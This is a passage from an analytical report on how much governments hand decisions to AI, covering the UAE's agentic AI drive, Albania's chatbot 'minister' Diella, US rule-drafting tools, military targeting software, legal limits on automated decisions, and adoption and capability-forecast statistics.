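At a workshop in Dubai on 9 August, more than 100 officials discussed how to classify tasks and how to extend agentic AI from routine services to policy, foresight and the structure of government, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026). The guiding principle was "human leads, AI enables", a phrase that the news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) attributes to Huda Al Hashimi, the deputy minister in charge of strategy. This principle is hard to reconcile with AI that decides without human intervention, unless leading just means setting the goals.

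Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026) makes the same point and adds that no government has published a reliable method for separating tasks an agent may carry out alone from those where it may only recommend. This is slightly overstated, because Germany's test of discretion is one such method. Under that test, software could check the injured man's earnings against a limit, but a person would make the medical judgement. A system that can reason is most useful where the rules don't settle the decision, so the test would also rule out much of what makes agentic AI attractive.

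Faisal reports that an "Agent Control Tower", which AI systems and human reviewers audit continuously, will oversee the UAE's agents. None of the official announcements described here mentions it, so the evidence for it is weak. An audit could find a pattern of bad refusals, but the injured man would also need someone with the power to reverse the refusal in his case.

The ministers and directors who run each body are best placed to overrule an agent, but the government judges them on how quickly they adopt AI. A director who made staff reread every refusal would protect claimants but appear slow to adopt AI. Voters couldn't correct this incentive, because the rulers choose the government and most residents are foreigners with no vote. The 2021 data-protection law lets people object to automated decisions, but as passed it exempted government bodies.

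### Thirty-two advisers to the Cabinet

The Cabinet AI Advisor, which serves ministers rather than claimants, is the part of the programme that most resembles the scenarios. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisers, which assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compare it with practice abroad and recommend what to do, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Unlike Albania's Diella, none of them holds a minister's title, but they could easily have more influence on policy than Diella does.

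All 32 advisers draw on an approved list of sources. This should keep out some invented or unreliable material, but it also gives a good deal of power to whoever approves the list, since all the advisers will miss anything it leaves out.

The system will also follow up, day and night, on how decisions are carried out. Ministers will therefore get both advice and reports on the results from the same system, which is risky unless civil servants, businesses and residents still feel free to bring them bad news.

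At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a system "to issue Cabinet decisions" with the support of agentic AI, so that decisions could be made quickly and work could continue without interruption. The government has not explained whether the software would only prepare the text and collect ministers' approvals between meetings, or whether some minor decisions would go out unless a minister objected. The second arrangement would be close to letting AI decide.

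Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, has its own government, which is moving in the same direction. According to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026), the council used an agentic AI platform in a meeting for the first time in September, and AI tools shaped the discussion of major public programmes. The council approved a wider liveability strategy and a nurseries project. As with Kristersson's second opinions, outsiders can't tell whether the platform changed either decision.

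### Drafting laws and cutting regulations

The UAE had planned to use AI in lawmaking a year before it announced the 50% target. In April 2025 the Cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to help write and revise legislation with AI, which it expected to make drafting up to 70% faster, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*. The AI was meant to connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects, and suggest amendments. People still enact the laws, but a system that selects which laws need attention influences the agenda as well as the wording.

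US officials have used AI to remove rules as well as write them. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had built a tool to find which of about 200,000 federal regulations no statute required. DOGE's slides proposed eliminating half of them. At the housing department, the tool had produced decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper the tool had misread the law in several places. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

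ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation wanted to use Google's Gemini to draft rules. Staff heard at a demonstration that the model could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and the department's general counsel told them that rules only had to be "good enough". The department regulates aircraft and pipelines, so a plausible-looking mistake that a reviewer missed could kill people. The model might also catch contradictions that people had overlooked for years, but the department would have to use some of the time it saved to check the model's work.

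In both American cases an official still has to adopt the rule or the repeal, normally after a public comment period, so the formal level of delegation is no higher than "recommends". The level in practice depends on how many sections each lawyer must review in a day, as it does for the caseworker with sixty files.

### Targets in the Iran war

The gravest decisions AI contributed to in 2026 were military. In the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February, Palantir's Maven software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Many people worked in parallel, so that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single strike. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to old intelligence, ignored warnings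 and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. If he is right about the final decision, Maven was below the top level of delegation. The person who approved the strike would then be formally responsible for it, but may not have had the time or information to see that the target was a school.

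### Legal limits

American law has no general ban on automated decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can strike down agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and in 1983 the Supreme Court held in *State Farm* that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for repealing a rule as well as for making one. A judge will therefore assess whether the reasons hold up, and may never learn that Gemini wrote them. In individual cases, the constitutional right to due process usually entitles people to notice and a chance to contest the loss of their benefits. This lets the injured man challenge an AI system's refusal, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will make the original decision.

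European Union law comes closer to such a guarantee. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. An agency may not be able to avoid this rule by having a caseworker click to approve each refusal. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits recommendation that caseworkers almost always accept could count as an automated decision.

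National legislatures can make exceptions to the European right if they provide safeguards, so a parliament could allow AI to settle benefit claims. The officials in the OECD working group, writing in their own names rather than the OECD's, agree that AI's capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing it. A parliament that legislated now would have to specify the safeguards before most governments have run an AI agent long enough to know how it fails.

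## AI ministers and other reports that overstated the facts

Some governments have announced AI officials long before they had software that could do the job. The best known is Diella, Albania's "AI minister". Diella is a chatbot that helps people use a government website, but anyone who saw only the headlines could reasonably have concluded that it awarded Albania's public contracts, which would be the highest level of delegation.

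### From chatbot to "minister"

Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the country's digital services, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. It launched Diella in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians apply for official documents. Before it became a minister, Diella had handled 972,000 interactions and issued 36,000 documents, according to government figures in Transitions' *Albania's AI Turn*. Ordinary software has long been able to issue certificates from a state register.

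On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented his new cabinet, with Diella as minister for public procurement, the process by which a state chooses the companies it buys from. He promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption is one of the main obstacles.

The next day, journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether Diella's appointment violated the constitution, and he stopped short of calling it a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). His decree then appointed a 16-member cabinet that did not include Diella. Article 2 made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports. The decree therefore gave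 Diella no powers. The opposition called the arrangement unconstitutional, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*. A legal expert told DW that only a person can be a minister under the constitution, because ministers have to answer to citizens.

On 18 September Rama showed parliament a three-minute video in which the avatar Diella, a woman in traditional dress, said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Opposition members banged on their desks until the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that the cabinet's programme still passed, with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. The vote put a government in office but gave Diella no authority over contracts.

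Diella has the face of the actor Anila Bisha, who signed a one-year contract in December 2024 for a chatbot on e-Albania. She says nobody told her that she would become a minister, and is suing for €1 million, according to Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. The government says her claim has no basis.

It is still unclear who would answer for a bad decision. The decree makes Rama responsible for the system. His office told the Albanian outlet Slow Media that Diella makes no administrative or legal decisions by itself, and that whoever uses it to make the final decision is responsible. A year after the appointment, Última Hora's *Ministra creada con IA, envuelta en corrupción* (2026) reported that the government had never named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. This matters little while Diella decides nothing, but if it starts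 recommending winners, an official could blame the system Rama set up, and Rama could blame the official who signed.

### Has Diella ever awarded a contract?

Fourteen months after its appointment, Diella was almost certainly not choosing contractors. On 17 November 2026, Rama presented a new model for centralised procurement and said the government was ready to start building the electronic system for it, so Diella could not have been using that system to choose them. Diella was "being prepared" for its part, according to a speech in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. The agency, which publishes the government's news, added that technology would support every stage but people would make the decisions. Rama's office had already denied that Diella made decisions at all.

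The plan itself is more modest than the headlines were. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists four tasks for Diella:

1. helping to draft the description of what the government needs
2. specifying which companies may bid
3. setting a price limit
4. checking that each bidder's documents are complete and valid

A human procurement expert would review the recommendations at each stage. None of the four tasks is choosing the winner, though setting the rules on who may bid can come close to it. If a tender for ambulances accepts only companies that have sold fifty to public hospitals in the past three years, perhaps only one company will qualify. If the software suggested that condition and an official approved it without thinking about it, the software would in effect have picked the supplier.

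By November 2026, Rama had said that Diella would also oversee how officials examine and evaluate bids. It would also open a virtual file on each business from more than 40 public registers, which could spare companies a good deal of paperwork. He also announced a second avatar, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. In the Media and Information Agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister gives autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

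In the same speech, Rama said the share of Albanian procurement procedures negotiated directly, without competition, had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. He also said 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If these figures are right, the improvement is a real achievement, but people and ordinary software produced it before Diella had any part in the work.

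### The investigation of the agency

In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The agency's director, its deputy director and the owners of two technology companies face charges, and a court has ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. As of August 2026 none of the accused had been indicted. The suspect tenders did not include the contract to develop Diella.

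The case weakens the argument that software would take corruption out of procurement, because people at the agency would still control the software. It doesn't show that Diella was corrupt, or that anyone built it corruptly. Kayser-Bril had warned in September 2025 that an opaque system for selecting bids could make collusion safer, because someone could change the code or tamper with the training data to favour a company, and might leave no trace. Rigging a tender by hand involves meetings, threats and wine boxes, which a prosecutor can find.

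The government responds that auditors will be able to check Diella's work. That would be a good answer if the auditors were independent of AKSHI and could see the system's instructions as well as its results, but the government has not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

### Four more cases

Estonia's "robot judge" is probably the most widely repeated example. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that the country's justice ministry had asked its chief data officer to design an AI judge for disputes over less than €7,000. Each side would upload its documents, the AI would rule, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. The ministry denied this in February 2022 in a statement titled "Estonia does not develop AI Judge". It said there had never been such a project, and that it was looking at automating procedural steps, such as orders to pay a debt. Software can handle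 much of that work with fixed rules.

Romania's government presented Ion in March 2023 as the world's first AI government adviser. Ion was supposed to find out what Romanians wanted and summarise it for ministers, and the prime minister demonstrated it in a live conversation. Kayser-Bril recounts that the conversation turned out to have been staged and that Ion's website stopped responding in early 2025. Even if Ion had worked, it would only have informed ministers, much as Consult does in Britain. Consult has published evaluations and has probably affected more government work than Ion did.

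AI candidates for office have mostly been people with a chatbot. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024, promising to let a chatbot make the decisions. He said he was the first person to put AI directly on the ballot, though the candidate was Miller himself. He won 327 of about 11,500 votes, or 2.8%. Andrew Gray, who called himself an AI-powered candidate, won 99 of about 36,000 votes in northern England in 2023. A Russian petition to nominate the voice assistant Alisa for president in 2018 apparently never led to an attempt to register Alisa as a candidate. A New Zealand chatbot called SAM became inactive two years before the election in which it might have run.

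Miller's proposal deserves more attention than his election result because his chatbot would have made the mayor's decisions, whereas Diella is a minister in title only. A mayor who signed whatever software produced would fit the definition of an AI-run government on a small scale. But voters knew what Miller was offering, and very few wanted it.

The fourth case, from January 2026, is a report that credited Diella with success in a job it had not started. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a translated summary of a *New York Times* article, cites experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations as finding that the AI ministry had made decisions on tenders more efficient and impartial. Yet the same summary says that Diella was expected to start assessing bids soon. An IT expert told Shehu the following month that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an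 autonomous decision-maker, and in November Rama said that work on the new system was ready to begin. The experts may have been describing what the ministry was meant to achieve, and the word "would" may have been lost in one of the retellings.

### How a plan turns into a fact

A government gets much of the benefit of an AI minister from the announcement alone. Albania received worldwide coverage within a day of announcing its AI minister, Diella. In February 2026, while Diella was still a chatbot, the World Governments Summit in Dubai gave it an award, chosen from more than 1,500 entries. Building a procurement system takes years and might fail, so a prime minister has good reason to announce early.

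Officials naturally describe a new project by its aim, and people who repeat the description tend to drop the future tense. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), an entry in the law firm's policy tracker, described Diella's main responsibility as overseeing tenders by "independently and objectively assessing each submission". This fairly summarized what Rama had promised, but it reads as if Diella had already begun the work. The United Arab Emirates' 50% target can be misread in the same way.

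Akin's entry is dated 11 September, before there was a decree to check. McCarthy Tétrault could have checked the decree before writing in December that Albania had formally named Diella a minister. Its article later explains that Diella will not make decisions autonomously, but someone who read only the headline would be misled.

Corrections are less interesting than the stories they correct. Few readers would care to learn that a chatbot has no legal powers, and an editor who ran the original story may not want to draw attention to the mistake. The first version lasted in these cases, though they are too few to show how much less corrections spread in general. Albania's public broadcaster still called Diella a minister in its headline about the November presentation, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026).

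Strange stories about software become easier to believe once people think of it as an official. *Albania's Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence Suspected of Bribery* (2025), published in December by the Latvian site bb.lv, falsely reported that Diella had taken €1.3 million. It quoted a lawyer who argued that his client had no body and so could not spend the money on expensive watches. Tirana Times found that Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, had published a false story about Diella at least five times, relying mainly on Telegram users. The real investigation of AKSHI, in which the suspects were people, became public that same December.

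### Four checks for a reader

Suppose a newspaper reports that a "robot caseworker" now decides disability claims. A reader could test the report with four questions.

1. *Who signs?* The refusal letter should name an official or an office, and some law or decree should give that office its power. If the law gives the software no power, the agency is still legally responsible.
2. *What does the system output?* The answer, which could be anything from a summary of the medical notes to a finished refusal, gives the level of delegation.
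3. *Is it in operation, and for which task?* Phrases such as "will", "aims to" and "is being prepared" describe a plan. The number of real claims it has handled is better evidence than a launch date.
4. *Who can overrule it?* Someone needs the authority to reverse a refusal, and enough time and information to use it. The useful figure is how often that person does so.

The table applies the checks to four of the cases.

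| | Who signs | What it outputs | In operation in December 2026? | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella | The officials who use it | Answers and documents for the public | As an assistant, but not in the new procurement system | Officials; in procurement, an expert at each stage |
| Estonia's "robot judge" | A human judge | Nothing | No, the ministry says it never had such a project | Does not apply |
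| Ion | Ministers | Summaries of public opinion, according to the plan | No | Ministers, by ignoring it |
| Miller's chatbot | Miller, if he had won | Decisions, according to his promise | No, he lost | Miller, though he promised not to |

The third check is the most useful here. It needs the words "for which task", because a spokesman could truthfully say that Diella is in operation.

The same questions can also expose an agency that understates how much it relies on software. For example, it may insist that a person signs every refusal when its caseworkers almost never overrule the software. Such understatement is more worrying than an AI minister because it doesn't attract attention.

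Transitions found that AKSHI limits what it discloses about Diella, citing national security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The government is therefore promoting Diella as a tool for transparency even though outsiders can't examine it. When readers can't find out how much a government has delegated to an AI system, they should treat the level as unknown rather than guess it from how exciting the announcement was or from whether the last one turned out to be empty.

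### Theatre, or a way to hide who decides

Artan Fuga, a professor of communications and member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, told DW that Rama had used AI to create "a second center of attention", so that the opposition argued about an avatar instead of the government's programme and legitimacy. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, since the suspect tenders did not include Diella and the prosecutors have not proved their case. Opposition politicians made a similar claim in 2025 but did not explain how the government would use Diella to hide corruption.

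If these cases are just publicity, they are weak evidence about whether governments are handing over decisions. They may even be slight evidence against the scenarios, because they suggest that a leader can gain the prestige of an AI government without giving up any control. Writers who cite Diella as an early sign of an AI-run state are relying on the announcement.

Fuga also thought the risks were real, because Albanians were hearing that "pure intelligence" could replace parliament's control of government. This supports a different reading, in which such stunts get people used to the idea of AI in office. That reading is plausible in Albania because Rama gave the software its title first and plans to give it work later. If Diella starts assessing bids in 2027, Rama won't need to announce a dramatic change, because the public has supposedly had an AI minister for procurement since 2025.

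It is unclear whether people have become more willing to accept AI in office. Cheyenne's voters rejected it, and Albania's opposition mocked it and fought it in parliament. A scandal at the agency that runs Diella could also make Albanians less willing to trust the next AI system, even one that might do some good. Nobody seems to have asked Albanians the same question before and after the appointment, so we can't tell whether it made them more or less willing to accept AI overall.

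The concern that Diella could hide who makes decisions is better founded, though for now it is about the future. A rejected bidder told that "Diella found your documents incomplete" may not know whether to complain to the official who approved the finding, to AKSHI or to Rama. Rama has also promised 83 AI assistants, which he introduced as Diella's "children", to his own party's members of parliament, and these could have a similar effect. They are due by the end of 2026 and are meant to brief members on debates they missed and suggest how to respond. A member who relied on one would get part of their view of parliament from software that the prime minister's government supplied.

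Attention to an avatar can also draw scrutiny away from less publicised systems. Albania is installing a surveillance network in 20 cities and at 28 border points, with 2,239 cameras that read number plates and 2,602 that monitor traffic. A company from the United Arab Emirates is building it for $113.6 million. The contract did not have to go through normal procurement because Albanian law exempts Emirati companies. Slow Media found no evidence of a public consultation, and the data-protection commissioner confirmed that nobody had assessed the effect on privacy beforehand. The police say their cameras do not recognise faces, and that they don't know whether other cameras do.

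The view that Diella is theatre fits what it has done so far. Whether the other view is right depends on what the government does with the procurement system once it has built one. It would then help to know how often the human experts reject Diella's recommendations, and whether a company that loses a tender can find out the name of the person who turned it down.

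## How fast governments have taken up AI since 2023, and how fast the scenarios assume

Announcements like Albania's are a poor guide to how fast governments are handing work to AI, so it is better to measure how much AI they use. Uptake can be measured in four ways. *Access* is how many officials could open an AI tool, and *regular use* is how many do so in an ordinary week. *Systems in operation* are the AI applications an agency runs in its daily work. *Decisions affected* are the claims, permits and tax bills that AI settles or shapes. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a chatbot platform to about three million people. This immediately increased access but did not in itself hand any decisions to AI. Only a count of decisions affected would show how close a country is to an AI-run state, and governments rarely publish one.

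### What American agencies report

The most useful public record comes from the United States, where a 2020 executive order required agencies to list their AI use cases. A use case is one application of AI to one purpose, such as sorting claims by urgency. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares three years of these lists.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
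|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases reported | 710 | about 2,130 | over 3,600 |
| Share held by the five agencies with the most | 65.5% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Average per large agency | – | 114 | 211 |
| Use cases flagged as serious for the public | – | 351 | 445 |

The total grew fivefold in two years, partly because of better reporting. The number of agencies submitting lists rose from 21 to 41, and the White House budget office clarified its instructions in 2024 and 2025. Some agencies listed ordinary statistics software such as Stata, occasionally more than once. But the average for large agencies nearly doubled in the last year, and Brookings concludes that AI use probably did expand.

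The growth is also uneven. Five agencies account for more than half of all use cases each year, though not always the same five, while the 11 small agencies that reported in 2025 had 60 between them. Figures for government AI adoption therefore mostly reflect a few departments, such as Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs.

The biggest gap in agencies' lists of their AI uses is military. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, and no agency has to list national security uses. Yet the Defense Department accounts for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, according to *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. The lists also leave out whatever DOGE did with AI, but they track civilian offices fairly well.

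Many of the 3,600 reported use cases were not yet in operation in 2025. Among those whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage. If the rest are similar, agencies were running roughly 1,450 systems that year.

The number of serious use cases comes closest to measuring how many decisions AI affects, but the definition changed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 agencies had to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes for people's rights or safety, while in 2025 they had to flag only those that form "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases across both years. Of the matched cases flagged in 2024, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it, including software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. Agencies usually explained dropping the label by saying that the output was not the principal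 basis for a decision, which they could say even if a caseworker accepted every recommendation.

Offices also apply the definition of "high-impact" differently. Two parts of the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, and only one of them called it high-impact. For more than 85% of high-impact systems already in use, agencies left out some of the required information about how they limit the risks.

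Even a perfect list would not show how many decisions AI affects. The Social Security Administration, which runs disability benefits, reported 17 systems for delivering services and processing benefits. Each counts once, though one might affect every claim in the country and another only a few hundred a year.

### Britain, the OECD and surveys of staff

In autumn 2023 Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies for its report *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). It found that 37% had put AI into operation, typically for one or two purposes, and 70% were piloting or planning AI uses. This is a good baseline for systems in operation, but a single survey can't show how fast use was growing.

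Some public-sector staff started using generative AI before their employers adopted it. In *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector*, Bright and colleagues (2024) surveyed 938 British professionals in education, health, social work and the emergency services. Of these, 22% were using generative AI and 45% knew of someone using it in their area of work. Most of them are not civil servants in ministries, but the survey shows why counts of official systems can miss a good deal of use, such as a social worker pasting case notes into a chatbot on her phone. Vaintrob cites US surveys in which public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did.

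The OECD's 2025 report *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* collected 200 examples of AI use across eleven functions of government. Many were in public services and few in policy evaluation, where the scenarios expect AI to matter most. The report may undercount AI use in policy work, because it depends on what governments choose to publicise, and ministers seldom publicise where their advice comes from.

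In these sources, the speed of uptake depends on what is measured. Access to AI tools can spread in days, and a fair minority of government staff were using them regularly within about a year of ChatGPT's release. The number of AI systems in operation has grown more slowly, and nobody has good data over time on how many decisions governments have handed over to AI.

### The speeds in the scenarios

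In the race ending of *AI 2027*, senior officials rely on Agent-5 by December 2027 and accept almost all its advice by mid-2028. That is far faster than any agency has installed an AI system, but this part of the story only requires a few hundred powerful people to open an app and like the answers, which an inventory would not record. Trump's session with Grok suggests that a leader can start using AI this way in an afternoon.

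The scenario's special economic zones are also new, so they have no old databases or procedures to replace. Its speed is least believable in the last step, when AI runs nearly everything by 2029. AI would need to have reached the offices that handle pensions, planning permission and disability claims by then, and the American record is direct evidence of how long that takes.

In AI 2027, the Defense Department first hires the fictional AI company OpenBrain in late 2026. The real department appears to have been ahead of that schedule in one respect. Press reports cited by Brookings say it used Claude, through a contract with Palantir, in the January 2026 operation to capture Maduro.

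Kulveit and colleagues give no dates, so a decade of slow adoption would not refute their argument. Uptake figures can test only their expectation that governments will adopt AI step by step for ordinary reasons. The fivefold growth is consistent with that expectation, but it is equally consistent with agencies adding thousands more tools and still making every decision themselves.

### How many doublings to half of all decisions

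Suppose AI settles 1% of a government's decisions today. If that share keeps doubling, the number of doublings needed to reach 50% is

log₂(50 / 1) ≈ 5.6

The share would double to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, then go through a little over half of another doubling. A government would have to double the share every 4.3 months to get there in two years, the deadline the United Arab Emirates has set for half its services. The American figures imply a much slower pace.

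| Growth rate used | Doubling time | Time from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a two-year target | 4.3 months | 2 years |
| All use cases, 2023 to 2025 | 10 months | 4.8 years |
| All use cases, 2024 to 2025 | 16 months | 7.5 years |
| Use cases flagged as serious, 2024 to 2025 | 35 months | 16.5 years |

The total took nearly eight months to double even between 2023 and 2024, when many more agencies began reporting. A two-year handover would therefore have to go almost twice as fast as in the fastest year on record, and sustain that pace throughout.

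The last column can't be read as a forecast, because the number of systems doesn't measure the share of decisions AI makes. If a benefits agency buys ten tools that draft letters, its count goes up by ten without AI making any more decisions. If it then lets its one eligibility system send out refusals without a person reading them, the share of decisions made by AI could go from 1% to 40% in a day while the count stays the same. The number of flagged systems is a closer measure, but the definition of a flagged system narrowed in 2025, so the figures probably understate their growth.

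The starting point is also a guess. With the same 10-month doubling time, AI's share of decisions would take 7.7 years to reach half if it started at 0.1%, and 2.8 years if it started at 5%. Growth also usually slows once the easy cases are gone. If the ratio of AI decisions to human ones doubled every ten months, rather than AI's share, getting from 1% to 50% would take 5.7 years instead of 4.8, a small difference compared with the effect of the uncertain starting point.

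### Capabilities that double every 3.6 months

AI itself has been improving faster than even the two-year target requires. The most widely quoted measure is the time horizon, used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve of success rate against human time and finds where it falls to 50%.

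That figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, 5.6 doublings take 20 months.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if those times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person differs from another, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI.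 A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The tasks also have answers that a computer can check. METR's new tests included work that calls for judgement, and models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up since companies introduced reasoning models in 2024, but warns that it may be weaker where correctness is hard to verify. Deciding whether a disability test is too strict is more like scoring an argument than fixing a program.

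Results from inside the companies are also less impressive. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's work. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, projections from METR's data gave September's best models a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes that OpenAI's figures imply. The comparison mixes different tasks and involves a good deal of reconstruction, and some of the jobs OpenAI's staff gave the models may have been impossible for anyone. But even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten, there would still be a large gap between how well the models do on tests and how useful they are in an office.

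### How the forecast has fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so events that filled 13 months of the story took 20 months in reality. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Scores on a well-known programming test reached 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

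If everything in the story slowed down equally, Cabinet members would come to rely on Agent-5 in about May 2029 instead of December 2027. After adjusting more carefully for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group put the progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The dates then moved back towards the original. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The estimate is for when a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) switched to a method based mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers, because they could not say what time horizon an automated coder would need. Their dates hardly changed in that update, *Q2.5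 2026 Timelines Update*, and they now estimate that events are moving at 70–90% of the story's pace.

The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected AI to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the research milestone at most a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

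Their main reason was a report published five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

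When an outcome is this unlikely under a forecaster's model, a large revision is reasonable. But this one relies heavily on one report about one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasting group has also changed its dates in both directions within two years, so another change would not be surprising.

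The group's February grading checked test scores, computing power, revenue and the speed of research, because the early part of the story gives numbers for those. None of these measures concerns government. Even if AI could do all white-collar work by a given date, a benefits agency might not let it do so by then.

A separate survey suggests that AI's effects on the wider world are much harder to predict than its technical progress. At the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them AI professionals who expected rapid progress, gave a project called AI Digest their forecasts for the year. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found that their typical forecast was close on most technical tests but less accurate on wider effects. They expected the leading AI companies' annual revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion, but they overestimated public worry, expecting 2% of Americans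 to name technology as the country's biggest problem when about 0.6% did. So AI's wider effects do not always lag behind what enthusiasts expect.

### Why offices fall behind the models

Federal budgeting begins about 18 months before the fiscal year starts. If the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, doubles every 3.6 months, it will double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. An agency that requested money for a system that can do one-hour tasks would receive it when models could do 32-hour tasks. It would then have to buy an outdated system or start the budget process again.

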